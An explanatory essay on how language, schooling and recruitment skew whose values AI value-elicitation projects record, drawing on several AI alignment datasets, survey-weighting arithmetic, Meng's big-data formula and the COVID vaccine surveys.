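# Representativeness bias in value elicitation: how language and education affect whose values get recorded

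## What value elicitation is and where people drop out of it

Value elicitation means asking people what matters to them, by survey, rating, vote or interview, and recording the answers for others to use. Social scientists do it to compare countries and track change over time. AI companies now do it to decide how a chatbot should behave when its users disagree about what makes a good answer. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one such exercise, in which about 1,000 people ranked AI answers to contentious prompts. The company's researchers used the rankings to propose changes to the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

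Value elicitation produces a set of value statements, each recording one value as a sentence, a survey answer or a structured card. People who act on these statements treat them as standing for some population. Their representativeness is how closely they match that population's values. Most projects check it by counting how many people from particular groups, such as women, older people or Kenyans, took part. That count can mislead because a group may be present in the sample but nearly absent from the final record. Coverage is the extent to which a group's values reach that record.

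### Values, preferences, opinions and rules

Psychologists use the word "value" more narrowly than most people do. In *Understanding values*, Shalom Schwartz describes values as beliefs, tied to feelings, about goals people find desirable. People rank their values by importance and use them to judge actions, policies and each other. Values also apply across situations, so someone who values honesty values it at work, at home and in politics. An opinion, which Schwartz calls an "attitude", concerns one object, such as a tax or a politician, and a rule or norm concerns one kind of conduct. Schwartz sorts values into ten broad kinds, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence.

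A preference is a choice of one option over another, and it may rest on several values or on none. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, give the example of a person choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. The person wants a place that is open and allows some intimacy. Both criteria shape the choice, but only the wish for intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cares about for its own sake. Klingefjord and colleagues find one-word values such as "freedom" or "honesty" of little use, because two people who say they value honesty may attend to different things when they try to be honest. They want to record what a person pays attention to in a particular kind of choice.

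How a project defines values affects whose values it records well. A respondent can mark "tradition" as important in a few seconds, but describing what they attend to in a hard choice takes a lot of talking. Some people have had far more practice at that kind of talk than others.

Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, does not define "values". Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 well-cited alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and scored each against a list of questions. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no specific group of people whose values the AI system should follow. The 79% is approximate, since the annotators agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defined the term. The 82% is partly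 a result of the sample, which Smart and colleagues built by collecting papers that cited four famous ones, most of them about training models on human feedback. The 91% is harder to discount, and it bears most directly on representativeness, because nobody can check whether a record of values matches an unnamed population.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that substituting preferences for values matters because preferences miss much of what values mean to the people who hold them, and because a single numerical score hides cases in which two values have no common scale.

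### Four ways of asking

AI developers mostly elicit values through ratings. Participants read two or more model answers to the same prompt, then rank or score them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores, and then adjust the chatbot until the reward model scores its answers highly. The raters are usually a small group of paid workers, though some projects recruit more widely. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for example, recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers. Raters never have to name their values, which someone else infers from the pattern of their choices.

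Survey questions have fixed wording and usually fixed answer options. The European Social Survey (2023), which covers many countries, includes a set of human values questions whose rationale closely follows Schwartz's account. Fixed questions make answers easy to compare across large samples, but they limit respondents to what the designers thought to include.

In statement voting, participants write short statements and vote on those written by others. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) used this method to gather public input for an AI model on Polis, an online platform that brings the most widely supported statements to the top. Voting is quick, but the meaning of a vote can be unclear. One resulting statement was that the AI should be fun, and Klingefjord and colleagues reasonably ask whether everyone who voted for such a statement shares a value.

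Interviews let participants answer in their own words and let the interviewer ask what they meant. Until recently, the cost of human interviewers kept such studies small. An AI interviewer, a language model that asks questions and chooses follow-ups based on each answer, removes most of that cost. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, used an AI interviewer to interview 80,508 people in 70 languages over one week in December 2025. Klingefjord and colleagues also used a chatbot interviewer, in a method they call Moral Graph Elicitation.

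### From the invitation to the result

Whatever the format, a person's values appear in the results only if the person gets through a series of stages, and language, schooling or cultural background can affect whether they pass each one.

People can't take part in a project if its invitation doesn't reach them. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) puts the number of people offline at 2.2 billion, most of them in low- and middle-income countries, and no online project reaches them directly. Many projects invite a narrower group than everyone online. Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its own chatbot, which gave it an opt-in sample, made up of people who chose to take part and had no known chance of selection. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), an opinion survey on AI development, acknowledges that it could not collect responses from rural communities with limited access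 to technology. Even after giving ten teams $100,000 each to try out forms of public input, OpenAI concluded that recruiting across the digital and cultural divide may need further investment in outreach and tools, The Decoder reported.

People next drop out because of entry rules, the most common of which concerns language. OpenAI's participants lived in 19 countries and could explain their rankings in their native language, but they had to be able to read English, a requirement OpenAI lists among its sources of selection bias. In many countries, people with more schooling are more likely to read English, so this requirement also tends to exclude people with less education. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* was available only in English, and European millennials were its largest group of respondents.

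People who take part must then understand the question. OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that almost one in three adults across the 31 countries and economies in its 2023 survey of adult skills scored at or below Level 1, near the bottom of the scale, in literacy or numeracy. OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024), a summary of the same survey, counts nearly 20% of adults as low performers in all the skills tested, from 7% in Japan to 44% in Chile. These adults struggle with simple texts, and a typical rating task contains several long texts. Official phrasing adds to the difficulty. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a chapter on AI in public deliberation, names migrants, older people and people with cognitive disabilities among the groups who would benefit from simpler institutional language.

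Understanding can also fail without anyone noticing. A question about obeying one's parents might measure respect for tradition in one community and fear of punishment in another. Survey researchers want measurement invariance, which means that a question relates to the underlying value in the same way in every group. Without it, answers that look normal mean different things in different groups.

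Then the participant has to produce an answer. Ticking a box is easy, but people often skip open questions. On a large American survey panel, the share of respondents who left an open question blank ranged from 3% to just over 50%, depending on the question (Asare-Marfo, *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*). Xu, in *Measuring the Response Quality of Open-Ended Questions*, cites earlier studies that link the quality of such answers to age, education and the device used. Questions about values are especially difficult. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people who are simply asked about their values tend to reply with goals, norms, rules or slogans. In the workshops behind *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), which dealt with language models as research assistants, participants often struggled to connect an AI's bad behaviour to any value. That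 subject is unlikely to attract people with little education, so schooling probably eases the difficulty without removing it.

Finishing a value elicitation study takes time and patience. The median participant in the study by Klingefjord and colleagues needed 15 minutes. OpenAI's participants worked through between 5 and 20 prompts, and for each one they read four answers, ranked them, explained the ranking and scored a list of criteria. Someone who reads slowly, or reads in a second language, needs more time and effort for the same task and has more reason to stop. Participants who stop early can also have all their earlier answers excluded. Anthropic, for example, filtered out interviewees who did not answer its question about concerns, which came after the question about hopes.

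Most answers in free text or speech then pass through a transcriber or summariser, increasingly an AI model, and can lose meaning there. The risk is presumably greatest in low-resource languages, which have little text or speech available for training AI systems, but it exists in any language. Anthropic had Claude place what each interviewee most wanted from AI in a single main category. One Korean interviewee wanted money to care for parents in retirement. Anthropic's researchers noticed from reading the quotations that East Asian interviewees often tied financial independence to family duty in this way. A table of categories would list such an answer under "financial independence" without showing what the money was for. Asking participants to check the summary would catch some of these losses, but OpenAI, for one, did not take its final proposals back to the people whose rankings had prompted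 them.

The last stage is aggregation. An aggregation rule turns many people's answers into one result, and it can discard a value that every earlier stage preserved. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that its participants shared. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule, while Klingefjord and colleagues describe it as a procedure that favours statements with support in several distinct clusters of voters. On either description, a value that matters only to one small group is unlikely to survive. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of the PRISM data, warns that merging everyone's ratings into one reward model can erase minority perspectives. The design of a study can also prevent a value from gathering support. In a follow-up study, OpenAI let participants write their own criteria for a good answer but showed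 those criteria to nobody else, so each criterion was rated only by its author.

### The recruitment gap and the recording gap

Survey researchers have long sorted such losses into two kinds. The online textbook Bit by Bit, in *The total survey error framework*, separates errors of representation, which concern whom researchers talk to, from errors of measurement, which concern what they learn from those people. Value elicitation needs a similar division, between losses that occur before a person begins to take part and losses that occur after. A recruitment gap is a skew that arises because some groups are not invited, cannot enter or decline. A recording gap is a skew that arises because a project captures some participants' values less fully or less accurately than others'. People who give up halfway count toward the recording gap, although many survey researchers would group them with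 people who never answered.

A hypothetical example shows how the two gaps combine. Suppose a project invites 1,000 people from each of two groups of equal size in the population. In Group A, 60% start, 90% of those finish, and 95% of the finished answers are usable. In Group B, the figures are 40%, 60% and 70%.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | People in A for each one in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
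| Started | 600 | 400 | 1.50 |
| Finished | 540 | 240 | 2.25 |
| Left a usable record | 513 | 168 | 3.05 |

Group A ends with three times as many records as Group B, although no single stage looks disastrous. The recruitment gap accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the recording gap for a factor of about 2. A project that published only the make-up of the people who started would report Group B's share as 40%, even though Group B supplied under 25% of the records.

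Where Group B drops out affects which fix would help most. If the project persuaded Group B to start as often as Group A and changed nothing else, Group B would leave 252 usable records. If it instead left recruitment alone and raised Group B's rates of finishing and of producing usable records to match Group A's, Group B would leave 342. With other numbers, improving recruitment could easily add more records than improving the later stages. The example also slightly overstates the project's success because it treats every usable record as equally good, and a record can pass as usable after a summary has dropped the part the participant cared about most.

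### Four views of the skew

On the recruitment view, the skew comes mainly from who takes part, so projects should recruit more widely and then weight the responses. Weighting means counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches known population shares.

People who blame the questions think the task itself causes the skew, because it requires reading long texts, explaining oneself in writing and reasoning in the abstract, which are skills that schools teach. They would change the task before inviting more participants.

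Advocates of AI interviewers think the main barrier is the fixed questionnaire, which cannot rephrase a question or ask what somebody meant. They expect a patient interviewer that speaks the participant's language to let many more people answer fully.

On the aggregation view, even a perfectly representative group of participants can produce a result that ignores some of them. Its supporters would therefore examine the aggregation rule before the choice of participants.

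These views differ on a few questions of fact. One is whether people with less schooling hold different values. If they don't, losing their records distorts the result much less. Another is whether the same person reports different values in different languages. If so, translating a questionnaire also changes the answers people give, as well as widening access. The case for AI interviewers depends on whether the tools interpret every group's answers equally well. All four camps need some way, statistical or otherwise, to check whether a group's values were recorded, because without one nobody can tell which remedy worked.

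## The view that recruitment and weighting can correct the skew

People who blame recruitment for the skew can point to the narrow rater pools of the first AI feedback projects. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 28 raters, all in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback for an influential 2022 dataset from Anthropic. A similar OpenAI project relied on 40 raters. Pools that small left out most of the world's countries, and the obvious remedy was to recruit more kinds of people. If some groups were still overrepresented, researchers could weight the answers afterwards.

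Careful recruitment has a good record of correcting the skew. Weighting can help too, but only under conditions that value elicitation often fails to meet. Adding more volunteers helps very little.

### Three projects that widened the pool

PRISM recruited 1,500 participants through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. They were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. For Britain and the United States, the researchers used samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies with quotas, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. Participants described their values in their own words, then held six conversations with chatbots and rated the answers on a sliding scale. Two of the conversations were meant to be about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial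 in their community.

The results support the idea that rankings depend on who does the rating. When the researchers ranked 21 AI models by participants' ratings, one model rose seven places when they counted only participants from Africa, and another fell seven when they counted only those from Asia. Both groups were small, and the researchers found that even samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings, so chance probably explains part of the movement.

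A second analysis is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of participants, let each group choose the model its members liked best, and measured how well that choice suited other people. In the American sample, all-male groups chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed groups. All-white groups chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. The population average hid that loss, which is a good reason to include enough minority participants to analyse separately.

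The characteristics that PRISM's researchers matched to the census did not include education. Nearly 59% of participants held a university degree, and only 43 people, just under 3%, reported that they had not finished secondary school. Prolific's filter admitted only people who said they were fluent in English, and about 99% of the text in the dataset is in English. The geographical spread is also thinner than the number of countries suggests. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 came from South Africa, and only nine participants in the whole dataset were born in India. The researchers acknowledge these limits and use the phrase "tyranny of the (English-speaking) crowdworker" to head one list of limitations.

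*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Meta researchers (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), goes further on language. It presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons between AI answers made by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, mainly French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. The researchers hired participants through a data-labelling company and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They also built a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but again not on education. Working in one's own language removes one barrier for people with little schooling, but it doesn't show that many of them took part.

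The same team did match on education in a separate survey, for which the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose the best of four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the four answers to differ in values. In some sets, one answer appealed to religious faith and tradition, another to secular reasoning, and a third fell between them. Other sets contrasted economic and physical security with self-expression. In every country, people's choices varied widely on both contrasts.

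When the researchers put the same requests to 21 language models, the answers in English fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side and matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of a model's four answers leaned towards tradition, or none leaned towards security.

This finding complicates the case for recruitment, even though it comes from people who recruit widely. In an ordinary rating task, models write all the answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, but if all four replies are secular, a devout participant can only pick the least bad one, and the project can't record that person's value despite having recruited them. The team instructed a single model to write four answers representing diverse values. The share of sets with at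 least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60% on average, and the share with a security-minded answer from 30% to 53%. No amount of recruitment would have had the same effect, because the improvement came from changing the task.

OpenAI's collective alignment study of August 2025 required participants to read English but not to write in it. About a third of them lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan. OpenAI says their education levels varied widely. To compare participants' rankings of answers with the Model Spec, the researchers had an AI model rank the same answers according to that document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted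 some of the changes proposed in response to these disagreements and put off or rejected others.

The 80% agreement rate should be discounted somewhat. The ranking model had earlier been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI thinks likely influenced how it read the Model Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training. More importantly for representativeness, the figure covers only people who can read and rank several English texts for each prompt, so people who can't read English had no chance to disagree. OpenAI acknowledges this selection bias, but its results don't show how large the bias is or in which direction it runs.

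### The people who stay outside

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reviewed the work of ten teams the company had paid to experiment with public input. Most of the teams had serious trouble recruiting people across the digital divide, because the platforms they used did not reach such people or did not operate where they live. One team, Ubuntu-AI, built a platform that pays African creative workers for material about their designs and backgrounds. Another, from the Philippine news organisation Rappler, reached people in person but found that speech recognition software worked poorly with the languages they spoke.

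Some teams also noticed that people who joined online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more enthusiastic about how AI models behave. This is a worse problem than a shortage of older people or farmers, because a project can check its share of farmers against a census but has no comparable figures for optimism. Here, optimism also affects both whether people take part and what they say.

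Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to Non-Adopters*, measured how far workers on Prolific, a popular source of study participants, differ from the public in their use of AI chat models. They surveyed 500 American Prolific workers in September 2025, and fewer than 5% had never used one. For comparison, they cite a Pew Research Center survey from June of that year, which found that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. The two questions aren't identical, since someone who has never used ChatGPT may have used another chatbot, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 60 points. Chatbot use has since grown, so the gap may now be smaller.

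Zhou and colleagues surveyed 230 people online and compared frequent chatbot users with "non-users", who used chatbots rarely or never. People with professional degrees were nearly three times as likely to be frequent users as people without a two-year college degree. Rural residents were 40% less likely to be frequent users than city dwellers, and women 30% less likely than men. When asked for the three most important kinds of task they wanted help with, non-users were over four times as likely as frequent users to include physical tasks and 60% more likely to include caring for others. Task preferences are not values, but a person who thinks first of caring for a disabled relative may well judge an AI answer differently from someone who thinks first of writing a report.

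The researchers also interviewed 23 non-users, many of whom had no objection to AI. They described learning new technology as slow and painful, often with nobody to help them. One had abandoned a nursing degree because she was uncomfortable with computers. People like her are unlikely to volunteer for a chatbot interview about their values, and would be at a disadvantage if they did. Even this study missed the people furthest from the technology, since everyone in it spoke English and could get online.

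Zhou and colleagues recommend, among other things, giving non-users' answers more weight than users' answers. With a similar aim, they randomly turned away some chatbot users when recruiting for their own survey, to keep the groups closer in size.

### What weighting does

In a hypothetical population, 60% of people have no degree. A project records the views of 1,000 people, but only 200 of them (20%) are non-graduates. Sixty percent of non-graduates hold a certain value, compared with 30% of graduates.

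| | Non-graduates | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 60% | 40% |
| Number of respondents | 200 | 800 |
| Respondents who hold the value | 120 | 240 |
| Weight for each respondent | 3 | 0.5 |

In the raw sample, 360 of 1,000 people hold the value, or 36%. To correct this figure, the researchers weight each group by dividing its share of the population by its share of the sample. Each non-graduate then counts as three people (60% divided by 20%) and each graduate as half a person (40% divided by 80%). After weighting, 360 non-graduates and 120 graduates hold the value out of a total of 1,000, which gives the true population figure of 48%.

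The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the result now depends heavily on 200 people. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted respondents who would give an equally precise answer. The usual formula divides the number of respondents by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. In this example the weights have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the effective sample size is 1,000 divided by 2, or 500. The margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to a little over 4, which most projects would gladly accept to remove an error of 12 points.

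Weighting reduces the effective sample size sharply when a group is very scarce. Suppose a project used the Prolific workers whom Zhou and colleagues questioned and weighted them to match the Pew figure. If exactly 5% of the 500 workers had never used a chatbot, 25 people would have to represent two-thirds of the country. Each of them would count about 13 times and everyone else about a third of a time, and the effective sample size would fall from 500 to 57.

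Weighting also requires at least one respondent from each group. OpenAI's study included no one who couldn't read English, so there are no answers from that group to weight. PRISM included 19 people whose education had ended at primary school or earlier. A researcher could in principle weight their answers to match the share of the world's population with that little education, but the result would depend on the views of just 19 English-speaking internet workers.

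Weighting corrects for the number of non-graduates, but it assumes that those who took part resemble those who did not. Suppose that in the example the non-graduates most attached to the value avoid online studies, so that only 45% of those in the sample hold it. The weighted result is then 39%, still 9 points too low. Researchers can narrow such gaps by weighting on more characteristics, such as age, region or chatbot use, provided they know each one for every respondent and for the population.

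### A value that the interview misses

All of this assumes that the record is accurate for the people it covers. Suppose instead that the interview records every graduate correctly but picks up the value in only half of the non-graduates who hold it. Graduates are more used to naming their principles. The non-graduates it misses might express the value through a story about their family, which the software files under a different heading.

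The record now shows the value for 60 of the 200 non-graduates and 240 of the 800 graduates, which is 30% of each group. Any weighting of the two groups therefore gives 30%, while the true figure is still 48%.

Better recruitment would not help here either. In a representative sample of 600 non-graduates and 400 graduates, the interview would record the value for 180 non-graduates and 120 graduates, which is again 30% of the sample. A sample ten times as large would give the same figure with a narrower margin of error.

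Anyone checking the results would also see no sign of a problem. The raw and weighted results agree, which analysts often take as a sign that the make-up of the sample hardly matters. The two groups appear to hold the value equally often, so a careful researcher might well report that education makes no difference, when non-graduates actually hold the value twice as often as graduates. Doubling the non-graduates' figure would correct the estimate, but the researcher would first need to learn, from a source other than the census, that the interview had missed half of the non-graduates who hold the value.

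Weighting affects the recruitment gap but not the recording gap. Supporters of the recruitment view can fairly reply that the recording gap may be small in practice, and the invented example can't show otherwise. But it does show that a project's weighted totals would look the same whether the recording gap was small or large.

### How far volunteers can mislead

Some researchers hope that a large sample can make up for unrepresentative sampling. Anthropic's 80,508 interviews with its own users are the largest example in this field. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived a formula for the size of the simple random sample that would be as accurate as a given non-random one.

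Meng's result concerns the gap between the average answer in a sample and the average in the whole population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population whose answers the project has recorded. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much people's answers differ. If everyone agreed, σ would be zero and a single respondent would be enough. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being recorded and giving a particular answer. When people who hold a value are more likely to take part than people who don't, ρ is positive and the project overstates how common the value is.

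To derive the formula, let R be 1 for each member of the population whose answer the project recorded and 0 for everyone else, and let G be each member's answer. The sample average of G equals the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation between R and G multiplied by their standard deviations, which are √(f(1 − f)) and σ. Dividing by f gives the formula. Every step is algebra, so the result holds for any sample, random or not.

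If 80,000 people volunteer out of a population of 10 million, so that f is 0.008, and ρ is 0.01, the middle term is about 11.1 and the error is about 0.11 standard deviations. For a value that half the population holds, the project would report nearly 56% instead of 50%. A random sample of 81 people would typically be off by about as much. The conventional margin of error for 80,000 respondents is about a third of a percentage point, so the reported figure would be off by about sixteen times its stated margin.

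A correlation of 0.01 would be negligible in most research, but in this example it means that 8.9 of every 1,000 people who hold the value volunteer, compared with 7.1 of every 1,000 who don't. A difference of that size could easily arise if, as OpenAI's grant teams found, people who are enthusiastic about AI are more willing to join.

Under the same formula, halving ρ would improve accuracy more than doubling the number of volunteers. If the project doubled its volunteers to 160,000 and ρ stayed the same, it would be as accurate as a random sample of about 163. If it kept 80,000 volunteers and halved ρ, it would match a random sample of more than 320. Random selection works because it makes ρ tiny, typically around one divided by the square root of the population, or about 0.0003 for 10 million people. Because that value shrinks as the population grows, a self-selected sample with a given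 ρ does worse in a larger population. Its error, relative to that of a random sample of the same size, grows with the square root of the population, which makes it especially hard to learn the values of humanity from volunteers.

Meng applied the formula to the 2016 American presidential election, where survey answers could later be compared with the actual vote. In a large election study, the correlation between having one's answer recorded and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005, meaning that his supporters were slightly less likely to have their answers recorded. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a random sample of around 400.

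Researchers who use the formula for value elicitation cannot calculate ρ from the sample alone, because the calculation requires comparing people who took part with people who did not. They need an outside benchmark, such as an election result. Meng also notes that the formula applies when the recorded answers can be trusted. If answers were misheard or misfiled in the interview, researchers face what he calls a much harder problem.

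### The vaccine surveys

The clearest real case comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when several large surveys asked Americans whether they had been vaccinated while health authorities were counting the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three of these surveys with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

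The largest of the three surveys, Delphi-Facebook, invited people through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse contacted people by text message and email and received about 75,000 responses per round. The third, by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, had about 1,000 respondents per round from a standing panel. Ipsos recruits the panel by post from a list of addresses and gives tablets and internet access to members who lack them.

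| Survey | Responses per round | High school education at most, before weighting | After weighting | Overestimate of vaccination, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 | 35% | 39% | 4 points |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14% | 39% | 14 points |
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 | 19% | 21% | 17 points |

The education figures come from March 2021. The true share of adults with at most a high school education was 39%. The smallest survey was by far the most accurate. Its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds, while the margins of the two big surveys almost never did. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April, Delphi-Facebook's quarter of a million weekly responses were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

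Household Pulse is the most instructive of the three for the recruitment view, because its staff did what the view recommends. They found too few people with little schooling and gave those they had more weight, until the sample matched the population exactly. In that survey, 39% of people with no more than a high school education reported being vaccinated, compared with 67% of people with a postgraduate degree, so the weighting must have removed some error, but the survey's estimate of vaccination was still 14 points too high. Presumably the less-educated people who answered a government text message were more likely to be vaccinated than those who ignored it. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political allegiance and rural residence, which the survey's weights didn't cover, may have played a part.

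The researchers tested the role of weighting more directly by weighting one round of the Axios-Ipsos data only by age and gender, which the Facebook survey also used. The estimated vaccination rate became about a point less accurate but was still only 2 points too high, while Delphi-Facebook's own estimate for the same period was 11 points too high. So most of Axios-Ipsos's advantage came from how Ipsos had found its respondents. The researchers also tried removing the 21 people in the round who had no internet access of their own. They were only about 2% of the 995 respondents, but removing them raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a point.

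Later work suggests that the American case was not an isolated one. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a survey with about 25,000 responses a week overestimated vaccination rates by an average of 37 points, a larger error than in the American case. A designed survey about a tenth of that size overestimated them by 14 points. For Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official vaccination rates among people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points, with most surveys too high. Smaller surveys can also be inaccurate. Of three other small or medium-sized American surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined, two missed the official figure.

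How much of this applies to values is debatable. Vaccination in 2021 was linked to trust in government and science, which also affects whether people answer surveys, so it may be an unusually bad case. Estimates of a value unrelated to the decision to take part would be much less skewed. But the vaccine question was easy to answer, since respondents knew their vaccination status and had only to say yes or no, so nearly all of the error must have come from who responded. A question about what someone values most would add any errors made in understanding the question and in explaining and summarising the answer.

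The vaccine surveys suggest that a project with a fixed budget would do better to recruit 1,000 people with great care, including some who need a device and help to take part, than to collect responses from 100,000 people who are already online. None of the three AI projects recruited with that care. They also couldn't check their results against official figures, which is how the errors in the vaccine surveys were found. No public agency counts how many people value tradition, so even a large error in a project's figure could go unnoticed.

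## The view that the questions themselves favour people with more schooling

People who hold this view would expect a skewed record even from a perfectly representative sample, because answering the questions takes skills that schools teach. Participants with little practice in those skills may leave a box blank, choose "don't know", agree out of politeness or give an answer that a scorer marks as simple.

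However, people with less schooling may also answer differently because they hold different values, in which case the question is working as intended. Researchers have had to work out which explanation applies separately for each questionnaire, and they have not always succeeded.

### Who answers "don't know"

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave an early, blunt version of this argument in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973). He challenged three assumptions behind every poll: that everyone can produce an opinion, that all opinions carry the same weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He thought complaints about pollsters' samples were mostly unfounded.

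His evidence came from the people who gave no reply, whom newspapers often left out of their reports. In French surveys, women gave no reply more often than men, and the gap grew as the questions became more political. The gap between people with more and less education grew as the questions called for more knowledge. On ethical questions, such as whether children should be punished, the social classes differed only slightly.

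The result for ethical questions counts against a strong version of this view, since it suggests that people of every class can readily answer questions about values. But much depends on how a project frames its questions. Bourdieu observed that working-class respondents treated relations between teachers and pupils as a moral matter, while upper-class respondents could treat them as a political one. He thought people drew many of their answers from a "class ethos", a set of values absorbed in childhood that they may never have put into words. OpenAI's project asked how a chatbot should handle political controversies, which is closer to the questions on which Bourdieu found wide gaps.

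The choice of questions also affected which class looked conservative. Support for sexual independence in marriage and for a less strict upbringing rose with education, while support for teachers' strikes fell as respondents' social position rose. Working-class people would therefore look conservative in a survey on the family but radical in one on strikes.

Bourdieu used an invented poll to show what happens when pollsters drop the people who don't reply. Suppose 20% of respondents support the government, 50% oppose it and 30% say nothing. Without the silent group, support is 29%. If the silent people all leaned one way, the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. In general:

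error = d × (A − S)

Here d is the share of people who gave no answer, A is support among those who answered, and S is support among those who didn't. True support is (1 − d) × A + d × S, and subtracting that from A gives the formula. If half of those who didn't answer supported the government, true support would be 35%, and the poll would be about 6 points too low. Leaving them out doesn't bias the result if their support matches that of people who answered, but the poll can't show whether it does.

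In *Silent Voices* (2004), the American political scientist Adam Berinsky tried to estimate the views of people who say they don't know where they stand. He calls the loss of these people from polls "exclusion bias". He found that Americans inclined to support social welfare programmes were less likely to state an opinion, so polls gave too much weight to opponents of a larger government role. Bourdieu would have expected an error in that direction.

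Berinsky found that some people kept quiet about school integration for a different reason. In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, Berinsky (1999) applied statistical models of who answers and who doesn't to a 1992 American election survey. He concluded that polls overstated support for government efforts to integrate schools, because some opponents said "don't know" rather than give an unpopular view. Since these opponents had an opinion and could have expressed it, a simpler question would not have drawn it out, though a more private one might have. The same method predicted the result of New York's 1989 mayoral election better than the pre-election polls had.

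Social position may matter separately from skill. *The willingness to state an opinion*, which builds on Bourdieu's work, reports that people on lower incomes say "don't know" to political questions more often than people on higher incomes, even after adjusting for education and cognitive ability. It suggests that this is because poorer people are less likely to feel entitled to a political opinion. Plainer wording would do little to draw an answer from a participant who suspects that nobody wants their view.

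Bourdieu's title claims more than this evidence can support, and Vyalykh (2021), in *And Yet It Does Exist!*, disputes his broader claim that public opinion is an artificial and partisan construction. His narrower point, that silence is unevenly spread and can shift the result, is much easier to defend. It also means that the choice of answer options matters. Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, note that earlier research saw little benefit in offering "don't know", since it shrinks the sample without improving the answers, but they argue that including it can still have important effects. A project that leaves the option out will have fewer gaps in its data, but some of its answers will be guesses.

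### Blank boxes and easy agreement

Open questions raise the same problem more sharply because participants have to supply the words themselves. The studies that Xu cites link the quality of open answers to education, but a poor answer can reflect boredom as well as difficulty. The political scientist John Geer argued in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (1988) that most Americans who left open political questions unanswered lacked interest rather than the ability to answer. But his respondents were talking to an interviewer, and typing an explanation is probably harder than speaking for someone who rarely writes.

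Short answers cause a different problem because they count as answers but are hard to interpret. Whoever summarises "respect in the family" must guess whether the participant meant obedience, courtesy or mutual care. A participant who writes three paragraphs leaves much less to guess. Even if both cared equally about the same thing, the record would describe the second participant's value more precisely.

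Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it asserts. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated it with an experiment in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, while about 57% of a comparable group agreed with the reverse statement, that social conditions were more to blame. In *Education Moderates Some Response Effects in Attitude Measurement* (1996), Narayan and Krosnick reanalysed experiments of this kind and found the tendency stronger among people with less education.

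Real differences in values can't easily explain that result. Two similar groups can't both have a majority for opposite views, so some people must have agreed because of the wording. The bias is a particular risk in statement voting, where a group that tends to agree will appear to support many statements that it would reject if they were worded the other way round.

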